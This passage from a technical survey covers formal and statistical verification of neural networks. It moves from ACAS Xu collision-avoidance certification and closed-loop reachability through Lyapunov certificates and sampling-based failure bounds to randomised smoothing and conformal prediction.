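If the check works correctly, the combined system meets the property in all 304,000 boxes. The proof covers the boxes where the network passed, and the table supplies the advisory in the others. A less accurate network therefore makes the system use more memory but does not make it less safe, at least as measured by agreement with the table.

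To store a failed box, the system needs a lower and an upper limit for each of three inputs, which makes six numbers of 4 bytes, or 24 bytes in total. The failed boxes took up 974 kilobytes for the early prototype networks, and about 4 kilobytes for each of two network designs that Damour and colleagues trained themselves. Dividing by 24 gives the number of failures:

| Networks | Storage for failed boxes | Implied failures | Implied certified share |
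|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | 974 kB | about 40,600 | 86.6% |
| New designs | 4.0 and 4.1 kB | about 170 each | 99.9% |

The 24 bytes hold only a box's limits, with no room for table values. Storing five 2-byte scores at each of eight corners would add up to 80 bytes per box. Even for the prototype networks, the total would be about 4 megabytes, a thousandth the size of the full table.

Slides in *CertifAI* (2023), from the Toulouse research institute ANITI, give direct counts for the same 304,000 boxes. For the prototype networks, verifiers had proven 254,670 boxes, or 84%, somewhat below the 86.6% implied by the storage figure. Three other types of network reached 90%, 92% and 94%. These were apparently not the 2021 designs, so the slides do not contradict the 99.9%. But even the best of them left about 18,000 boxes unproven, over a hundred times as many as the storage figures imply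 for the 2021 designs, and the slides do not explain the difference. A direct count is therefore needed to confirm the 99.9%.

The new designs may have done better partly because Damour and colleagues trained them on the same table that they used for the check, while the prototype networks may have been trained on a different one. They also used every entry for both training and evaluation. Evaluating a network on its training data is normally bad practice because the network can memorise that data, but here the table is the requirement, so memorising it is the goal.

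The share of proven boxes, like average agreement between networks and tables, may hide a higher failure rate in encounters that call for a turn. Beyond 10,000 feet, about 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", so many distant boxes are easy to prove.

Fixing the speeds limits the certificate more severely, because a single pair of speeds is a slice with zero volume in the full five-input domain. Damour and colleagues argued that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case, because the table gives similar advisories to slower aircraft. That is a reason to expect similar results at other speeds, but the proof does not cover them.

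Letting both speeds vary multiplies the number of boxes by 121, to 36.8 million. According to ANITI, verifying the prototype networks on all of them would take more than a year. Verifying an adversarially trained network took 29 days and proved 93.4% of the boxes. Verifying a network built with deel-lip, a software library that limits how fast a network's output can change, took three days and proved 92.9%.

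## Verifying a controller over time

The maps in the previous section describe single outputs. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the next input it receives, so it can meet a property at every step and still fail in the long run.

Suppose a device has to stay near x = 0, and its deviation x grows by 10% every second unless a controller pushes back. A network with two ReLU units chooses the push u, which gives the next state x′:

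u = 0.3 − ReLU(0.6x + 0.3) + ReLU(0.6x − 0.3)

x′ = 1.1x + u

The network's push is −0.6x for small deviations x and never exceeds 0.3 in either direction. We can easily prove that the network pushes towards zero from every nonzero deviation. But at x = 3.1, the deviation grows by 0.31 and the push removes only 0.3, so the next deviation is 3.11. The deviation keeps growing even though the network always pushes towards zero.

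Proofs about single ACAS Xu advisories have the same limitation. One standard property requires the network to advise a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran point out that meeting such properties does not prove that the aircraft avoid each other. Avoidance depends on how the ownship responds to that advice and what the networks advise afterwards. A proof about the closed loop, meaning the controller together with the physical system, therefore needs equations of motion as well as the network.

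### Enclosing future states

Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states and computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

The sets are usually larger than necessary, and the excess can grow. Suppose the device starts with a deviation of at most 0.1. The network's output is then exactly −0.6x, so x′ = 0.5x and the deviation halves at every step. A simple interval calculation instead bounds 1.1x within ±0.11 and u within ±0.06, then adds the two to get ±0.17.

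| Step | Largest real deviation | Largest deviation in the enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.0016 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 0.0002 | 3.18 |

After nine steps, the enclosure includes deviations above 3, from which the device would never recover. The bounds on u were exact at every step. The error arises because intervals discard the dependency between 1.1x and u, and each step starts from the previous step's error.

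Better methods keep track of how u depends on x. If a verifier can bound u to within δ of −0.6x, each step turns an enclosure of radius r into one of radius 0.5r + δ, so the radius settles at 2δ. This works because the controlled device shrinks errors near zero. Between 0.5 and 3, where the push is at its limit, x′ = 1.1x − 0.3, so any error grows by 10% per step while the device stays there. Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes reduces the error at the start, but the verifier then has to track every box.

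### Searching backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop of the ACAS Xu prototype networks. They used favourable assumptions, since a system that is unsafe under these has little chance under realistic ones:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed, and follows each advisory exactly and at once.
- The networks issue one advisory per second, and the analysis checks for collisions only at those moments.

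A collision here means a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the networks' range. The ownship may fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200.

Instead of following every possible encounter forwards, Bak and Tran started from the collisions and worked backwards. They also rounded the physical state (relative position, ownship heading and both speeds) before computing the network's inputs, so that finitely many network runs cover all cases. The search has five steps:

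1. Divide all possible collision states into small cells. With cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 combinations, including the previous advisory and whether the aircraft are at the same altitude throughout.
2. For each cell, compute the exact set of states one second earlier. This is possible because the motion is linear for any fixed turn rate.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state that overlaps this set. Keep only the parts where the network gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
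4. Repeat from the remaining states until none are left or one lies outside the networks' range.
5. If one lies outside the range, a path to a collision exists in the rounded system. Replay it without rounding. If the original networks avoid the collision, make the cells smaller and try again.

If no path reaches back to the start of an encounter, the rounded system is proven safe. Bak and Tran also proved that repeated refinement eventually either produces such a proof or finds a collision in the original system.

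The search usually found collisions with the original networks in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four in detail:

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship is too slow to escape. |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The ownship is clear of the intruder's path, and the network turns it back into that path. |
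| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The aircraft start at different altitudes, and the network keeps advising right turns until they meet. |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. |

The second case is the most worrying. Given their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned. After nearly a minute of turns, they were 254 feet apart. A safety assessment that compares total collisions with and without the system can miss such a case, because the system may prevent more collisions than it causes.

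The third case barely counts as a collision, at a distance of 498.5 feet. In the fourth, the intruder's bearing passes directly behind the ownship, where the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles mean the same direction, but the network receives very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. A network given the sine and cosine of the angle would not have this discontinuity in its inputs.

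In 150 million random simulations at equal altitudes, about 1 in 88,000 ended in a collision. In another 150 million with changing vertical separation, about 1 in 21 million did. The fastest ownship in any simulated collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found collisions at 882 and 964. The simulations estimated how common collisions were but missed ranges of speed in which they can happen.

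Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast ones. Using cells of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, they proved that the rounded system avoids every collision if the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The slowest cell took 63 seconds. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, where they found the collision at 964 feet per second by refining the cells.

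The certified range has little practical use, because 1,000 feet per second is faster than sound at airliner cruising altitude, and few unmanned aircraft fly that fast. The proof also covers only the rounded system, not the original networks. Because the proof checks for collisions only once per second, it can miss one that happens between checks. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets would extend the analysis to continuous time.

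Proofs are much faster if the speeds are fixed. With the ownship at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, certifying the rounded system took 61 seconds. An earlier forward analysis of a similar but simpler system took 227 processor hours at those speeds, though it could also allow for sensor error and delayed responses.

### What current tools can prove

The ARCH workshop runs a yearly competition for tools that verify closed-loop systems containing neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks with 2 to 12 state variables. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the properties cover 0.4 to 40 seconds of operation, or 10 steps for the one discrete-time benchmark.

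At least one tool settled every problem in ten of the benchmarks, although one of these, on vertical collision avoidance, was simplified. Its property should hold for every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools used a fixed rule to choose the acceleration. No tool solved the other two benchmarks, spacecraft docking and balancing a pole on a cart, for their full sets of initial states.

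| Benchmark | State variables | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Refuted by three tools, in 2 to 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proven by CORA in 33 s and by CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | Proven by CROWN-Reach in 135 s and by CORA in 412 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | Proven by all four tools, in 2 to 33 s |
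| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Proven by CORA for a smaller initial set only |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Proven by JuliaReach for a smaller initial set only |

Tools proved the property for a quadrotor with 12 state variables but not for a spacecraft with four, so the number of state variables does not explain these results. On the docking benchmark, simulated runs looked stable while CORA's enclosure "explodes over time", as in the small example above. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear property, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. For the pole, they suspect that frequent control updates are the cause. The controller updates every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions in 10 seconds, and each one can add to the enclosure error.

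Whether a tool can verify a controller depends heavily on the size of the initial set. CORA verified the pole benchmark after reducing the range of each variable to 40%, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor for initial values within ±0.4 of zero, but succeeded within ±0.004. Because six variables vary, the smaller set has a trillionth of the volume. CROWN-Reach verified the full set by dividing it into 1,024 boxes.

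Another result depends on how the model treats time. Three tools proved the single-pendulum property for a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, checked the same property for the same network but modeled the output as changing continuously, and it found a violation.

Progress has been slow by this measure. The 2026 competition reused the previous year's benchmarks, and the set of proven, refuted and undecided problems hardly changed, although JuliaReach became two to four times as fast on several of them.

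### Certificates for unlimited time

Reachability analysis normally covers a fixed number of steps. A certificate can cover unlimited time by assigning a number to each state and showing that one step never changes this number in the wrong direction. The verifier then analyses only one step, so enclosure error does not accumulate.

A barrier function B proves that the system never enters an unsafe set. In discrete time, it has to meet three conditions:

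- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0

The system starts where B is at most zero and can never leave that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state. Suppose the small device starts with a deviation of at most 1, and deviations of 2.5 or more are unsafe. The function B(x) = x² − 4 proves safety, because any deviation of at most 2 is followed by one of at most 1.9.

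A Lyapunov function V proves more, because it shows that the system settles at a target state x*. The set of all initial states from which this happens is called the region of attraction. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use these conditions on a set S around the target:

- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state in S
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every state in S, where κ is a small positive constant
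- x′ is in S whenever x is

Each step reduces V by at least a fixed proportion, so V shrinks towards zero and the state approaches the target. The set S is therefore a certified part of the region of attraction.

For the device, the target is 0 and we can try V(x) = x²:

1. For deviations up to 0.5, x′ = 0.5x, so V falls to a quarter of its value.
2. For x between 0.5 and 3, x′ = 1.1x − 0.3. This is positive and smaller than x, so V falls here too. The same holds for negative x by symmetry.
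3. At x = 3, the next state is also 3, so V stops falling. The real region of attraction is −3 < x < 3.
4. With κ = 0.1, the condition requires 1.1x − 0.3 ≤ √0.9·x, which holds only up to x = 1.98.

The certificate with κ = 0.1 covers about two thirds of the real region. The device also recovers from deviations between 1.98 and 3, but too slowly at first to meet the condition. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives a similar example, a controller that keeps an iron ball suspended. The paper's numerical results suggest that the ball also recovers from states outside the certified region.

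### Learning the certificate with the controller

For more complicated systems, nobody knows a good V in advance, so researchers train it together with the controller. Yang and colleagues repeatedly use gradients to search for states that violate the conditions, then adjust V and the controller to remove the violations. This search is fast but doesn't prove that the conditions hold, so after training, the verifier α,β-CROWN checks them over a whole box of states.

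They also changed what the verifier has to prove. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, then certified the largest region of the form V < c that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues choose a threshold ρ and require each state x in the box to satisfy one of two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so that x is outside the region to be certified
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x′ is still in the box

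The certified region can then extend to the sides of the box. If the box is a square and V is the squared distance from its centre, the older method can certify at most the largest circle inside it, or 79% of the area. The corresponding ball fills only 8% of a cube-shaped box in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight, so the restriction excludes a larger share of the box as the number of state variables grows.

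*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced CT-BaB, a method that enlarged the regions further. It trains on a verifier's bounds over small boxes rather than on individual violations, and splits the boxes where the bounds are too loose. The final verification starts from these boxes. Training also has to reward a large region, because a network could otherwise meet the conditions by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere.

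The table compares the two methods. Each volume is a product of quantities such as angles and speeds, so volumes can be compared only within a row. The last column gives the CT-BaB region as a share of the box that Shi and colleagues searched, calculated from the published limits of each box.

| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues: volume, time | CT-BaB: volume, time | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
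| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 239, 33 s | 505, 1.8 s | 88% |
| Vehicle following a path, large steering limit | 2 | 18.3, 39 s | 20.8, 3.0 s | 58% |
| Pendulum, only its angle measured | 4 | 6.26, 94 s | 12.2, 5.3 s | 52% |
| Planar quadrotor, full state known | 6 | 3.29, 1.1 h | 54.4, 49 s | 1.0% |
| Planar quadrotor with LiDAR | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.8 h | 0.11% |

For the LiDAR quadrotor, the certified volume is 164 times as large as before, which makes the region about 1.9 times as wide in each of the eight dimensions if the growth is spread evenly. A region that fills 0.11% of an eight-dimensional box has the same volume as a box with sides 43% as long. The full box may include states from which no controller with the same power could recover, so a low share does not show that the controller is poor. The verifier proved the conditions throughout each region, but the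 volumes are estimates from counting grid points.

The 0.8-hour time for the LiDAR quadrotor also depends on reusing the boxes from training. When the verifier started from the whole box instead, it timed out after 12 hours.

States near the target are hard to verify because V changes less and less as the system approaches it, so even a small error in the bounds can leave them undecided. Yang and colleagues made their verifier favour splitting the box at the target. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, instead leave a small region around the target out of the proof. Their certificate shows that the system enters this region and stays there, which they consider sufficient for most practical purposes. They work in continuous time, where the rate of change of V must be negative. They report certified volumes 5 to 150,000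 times as large as those of earlier methods.

Yang and colleagues found that the code behind an earlier proof, for a drone that takes off vertically, had skipped parts of the box. After they corrected the code, the earlier method could no longer train a controller that passed verification. CT-BaB has since certified a controller for this drone, which has six state variables.

All of these proofs assume known equations of motion, and the largest system has eight variables. Yang and colleagues hope to extend their approach to controllers that use camera images. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes a way to enlarge a certified region without retraining the networks, but leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

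## Bounding the failure rate by sampling

When a system is too large or too poorly understood for a proof, a developer can run it on random inputs and calculate an upper limit on how often the property fails. The calculation uses only the numbers of passes and failures, so it works for a network of any size.

### Counting passes and failures

Suppose the property fails with probability p on an input drawn from the operating distribution. The chance that n independent tests all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p, at a confidence level of 1 − α, is the failure rate at which a clean run would have probability α:

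(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/α)/n

At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. After 3,000 such tests, the bound is 0.0998%, or about one in a thousand. Raising the confidence to 99.9% with the same tests increases the bound to only 0.23%.

The 95% describes how reliably the procedure produces a correct bound, not the chance that this particular network meets the bound. That chance also depends on how plausible each failure rate was before the tests.

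If some tests fail, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives a lower and an upper limit. For k failures, the lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. For 3,000 tests, the intervals are:

| Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0008% to 0.19% |
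| 3 | 0.10% | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.16% to 0.61% |

The upper limit for zero failures is 0.12% rather than 0.10% because the interval reserves half of its 5% error for the lower side.

These intervals are wide when failures are few, even after many tests. Bak and Tran's 150 million ACAS Xu simulations with changing vertical separation produced about seven collisions. The interval for the collision rate runs from one in 53 million encounters to one in 10 million.

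### Tolerance limits

Sometimes the developer has no pass mark and wants to know what range of outputs to expect. Suppose a simulated car brakes 2,995 times under random conditions, and the longest braking distance is 41 metres. The developer can then be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of further runs, with conditions drawn the same way, will exceed 41 metres.

To see why, consider the worst 0.1% of all possible runs. If the sample includes at least one of them, then at most 0.1% of runs can be worse than the sample's longest distance. The sample misses them all with probability 0.999ⁿ. For a general share R of future runs that should stay within the limit, this gives the result that Wilks published in 1942:

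1 − Rⁿ = confidence

With R = 0.999 and 95% confidence, n = ln 0.05/ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, so the developer needs 2,995 samples. This is the zero-failure formula with R = 1 − p, but the developer can take the limit from the data instead of fixing it beforehand. Bounding the outputs on both sides, using the sample's minimum and maximum, takes 4,742 samples. Marzari and colleagues use the one-sided version to label boxes in ε-ProVe.

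Wilks's result does not depend on how the outputs are distributed, but it does not show how bad the exceptions are. The remaining 0.1% of runs might take 42 metres or 400. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, address this with extreme value theory, which studies the largest and smallest values in samples. They estimate the range of every unit in a network from samples and give these ranges to a verifier that uses linear relaxation.

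In their small example network, the output ranges from −33 to 18.89, but interval bounds give −56 to 32. Sampled ranges can instead be too narrow, because a sample may miss the extremes. With narrower ranges, fewer units appear unstable and the final bounds are tighter. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli report certifying changes up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN could, with a confidence of at least 99%. That confidence rests on the assumption that extreme value theory describes the network well, which is stronger than what Wilks's result requires.

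### One failure in a billion

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion tests with no failures. At a million runs per second, the speed of the small networks above, this would take about 50 minutes. It would take far longer if each test were a whole mission run in real time.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets it runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies under test, the average wait for one failure is 114 years. Reaching 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take three times as long, with no failures in that time. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes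 that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

Faster testing helps only in some cases. Butler and Finelli's flight-control example processes ten inputs per second, or 360,000 per mission, so the system must have at most a 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ chance of failing on each input. Showing this would take about 10¹⁵ tests without a failure, even if the inputs were independent. At a million tests per second, one processor core would need 34 years and 10,000 cores about 30 hours. That is feasible today, but only for a network that runs quickly and a property that a program can check. The simulated inputs would also have to match real ones closely enough to support a claim about such rare events.

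Measuring a low failure rate takes more samples than bounding it. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability near 10⁻ʳ to within 10% takes about 10^(r+2) samples, which is 100 billion for a probability of one in a billion.

### Rare-event estimation

If the network's output shows how close it came to failing, a sampler can approach the failures in stages. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use a method called adaptive multi-level splitting. It requires a score that is 0 or more when the property fails and negative otherwise. For a classifier, the score can be the highest output among the wrong labels minus the output for the correct label. With their usual settings, the method works as follows:

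1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the input distribution and compute their scores.
2. Find the level that the highest 10% of the scores reach.
3. Discard the other inputs and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, and reject any step that would take it below the level. The steps must also respect the input distribution.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the shares that survived at each level.

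If eight levels each keep 10% of the inputs and 30% of the final set fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁸ × 0.3, or three in a billion. At a true rate of one in a billion, the method needs about eight rounds of moves with 10 million network runs each, or 80 million runs in total, compared with 100 billion for plain sampling. The method's typical error would be about 9% if the random steps worked perfectly.

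Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 properties of this network, of which 172 had counterexamples. The splitting method found counterexamples to all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion inputs found none for eight of them. The splitting method typically took 3 seconds per run instead of 3 minutes. It also agreed with plain sampling on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters when failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

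The method gives an estimate without a confidence level. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, decided against it because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees. If no failures exist, the level never reaches 0, so the method stops when its estimate falls below a chosen threshold and reports zero. That zero is therefore heuristic, however small the threshold, but any failure the method finds is a real counterexample.

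The method assumes a known input distribution, a score that varies continuously and random steps that explore the whole region above each level. It also works well only if scores rise as inputs approach a failure. Suppose a domain has a billion equally likely cells, and the network fails in one of them. If the scores elsewhere don't help locate that cell, any method has to test about 950 million cells to have a 95% chance of finding it. Rare-event methods can use far fewer tests only because they assume that the scores do help locate failures.

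Importance sampling is another way to use hints. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes drawing some samples from the original distribution and extra samples from a region where a learned model predicts failures, then weighting each result to correct for the oversampling. If half of all samples come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 2, and this limit makes a valid confidence bound possible even when the learned model is wrong. But only that half can be relied on to find failures the model misses, so guaranteeing a failure rate below one in a billion would still take billions of samples.

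For small networks, a verifier can bound the probability of a safe output without sampling error. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* uses samples only to decide where to split the domain. The range it computes for this probability is guaranteed, but still depends on the assumed input distribution.

### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also produce a certificate that covers every input near a given one, if the developer changes the system. Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. For an input x, g(x) is the label that f is most likely to give to x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. The developer estimates g(x) by running f on many noisy copies of x and taking the most common label.

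Cohen and colleagues proved that if f gives a label to the noisy copies with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g returns that label everywhere within the distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a Gaussian distribution lies. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

Among all classifiers that give the label with probability p, the one most vulnerable to a shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. For this classifier, moving the input by a distance d lowers the label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Since no other classifier does worse, the proof does not depend on the network's architecture or size.

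Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate the Clopper-Pearson lower limit on p, at 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, use it in place of p to compute R. Otherwise, give no certificate.

Suppose σ = 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat". The lower limit on p is about 0.989, and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, so R = 0.5 × 2.29 ≈ 1.15. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues note that a distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel from black to white or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each.

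This randomised certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so an organisation that certifies 50,000 images should expect up to 50 false certificates. Because the certificate covers g rather than f, the deployed system must also take the noisy vote. It uses a finite number of noisy copies, so it may abstain or, rarely, return a different answer from g. When Cohen and colleagues tested their system on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies per image and on 1% with 10,000.

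The number of samples limits the certified distance. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993, so R cannot exceed 3.81σ. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, and 5σ takes 24 million. More noise raises the maximum distance but makes images harder to classify. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 50-layer network, from *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022).

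| σ | Largest possible R | Distance 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67.2% | 50.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 58.1% | 48.6% | 37.7% | 27.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 3.81 | 44.9% | 38.0% | 32.4% | 26.8% | 21.1% |

### Smoothing in high dimensions

The method is much weaker if every pixel may change a little, the kind of change most verifiers check. Changing each of d values by ε moves the image by ε√d. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. The example's certified distance of 1.15 therefore allows a change of only 0.003 in every value, or three quarters of one step on the 0–255 scale. Allowing 8 steps in every value would require a certified distance of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, σ would then have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

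Other kinds of noise do not solve this problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that for a large class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable change per pixel shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Gaussian noise is as good as any in this class, up to a constant factor. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) found that any noise that works for every classifier must eventually obscure the image as d grows.

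For the ordinary distance, dimension matters less. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper limit on R of 5/√d times the typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise that length is about σ√d, so the √d cancels and the limit is roughly 5σ. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can also tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels contain similar information.

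### Current smoothing results

Recent work often places a denoiser in front of the classifier, so that the classifier does not have to learn from noisy images. The denoiser can be a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combines a diffusion model with a pretrained classifier that labels 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that a denoiser's errors can make images differ from those the classifier was trained on, especially at high noise levels. They therefore trained the classifier on the noise it handles worst, and report the best results so far on ImageNet and two smaller datasets.

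Researchers measure progress in randomized smoothing partly by the average certified distance, which can be misleading. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can score arbitrarily high on this measure. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right on a tenth of them, and because noise never changes its answer, raising the noise level σ increases its average without limit. They also found that training methods with better averages consistently made classifiers less robust on difficult images. Certified accuracy at several distances is more informative.

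Certification is still slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 images at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast, by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. The paper describes its certificates as statistically sound, but the theorem requires a lower limit on p, so the approximation's error must also be bounded.

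### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to each prediction, chosen so that the resulting range contains the true answer at a stated rate. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. In the split version of the method, the developer trains a network on some patients and sets others aside for calibration. Suppose there are nine calibration patients and the goal is 80% coverage:

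1. Run the network on the nine patients and record how far each prediction is from the truth. In order, the errors are 0.8, 1.5, 2.1, 2.9, 3.6, 4.4, 5.2, 7.0 and 11.3 mmHg.
2. Multiply the desired coverage by the number of calibration patients plus one, and round up. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8.
3. Take the eighth smallest error, 7.0, as the margin.
4. If the network predicts a drop of 12 for a new patient, report a range from 5 to 19.

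The new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten patients' errors. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the range contains the true value. This works for any network, however inaccurate, because a poor network gets a wider margin. For 95% coverage, step 2 gives 0.95 × 10, which rounds up to ten. There are only nine calibration errors, so the range has to be infinite. A finite range requires at least 19 calibration patients.

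Conformal prediction gives a statistical bound without a separate confidence level. The 80% coverage is an average over random draws of the calibration patients and the new patient. Coverage for a particular set of nine calibration patients may be higher or lower, with a 7% chance of being below 60%. A developer who needs a confidence level for one particular calibration set can instead use a tolerance limit on the errors.

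The coverage is also marginal, meaning that it is an average over new patients. Barber and colleagues point out that a method with 95% coverage might always be wrong for patients under 25, provided it does better than 95% for everyone else. Conditional coverage would require 95% coverage for every possible combination of age, history and symptoms.

Useful conditional coverage is impossible without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that if a method has conditional coverage for every possible distribution, then when inputs vary continuously, its ranges must have infinite expected length at almost every input. The calibration set almost never contains a patient whose measurements exactly match the new patient's. Without an assumption that similar patients respond similarly, the new patient's response could be anything, so only an infinite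 range is safe.

One compromise is to require 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Requiring 99.5% coverage overall is enough to achieve this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. The resulting ranges are much wider, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if it must meet the requirement for every possible group of that size. The ranges can be narrower if the developer applies the requirement only to certain groups, such as patients with similar measurements.

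The same compromise appears in versions of smoothing that need less computation. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the noisy votes, then uses conformal calibration to turn its predictions into certified distances. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes certificates that need less computation and have marginal guarantees. These guarantees hold only for a stated share of inputs, so they are statistical bounds rather than randomised certificates.

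### Dependent samples

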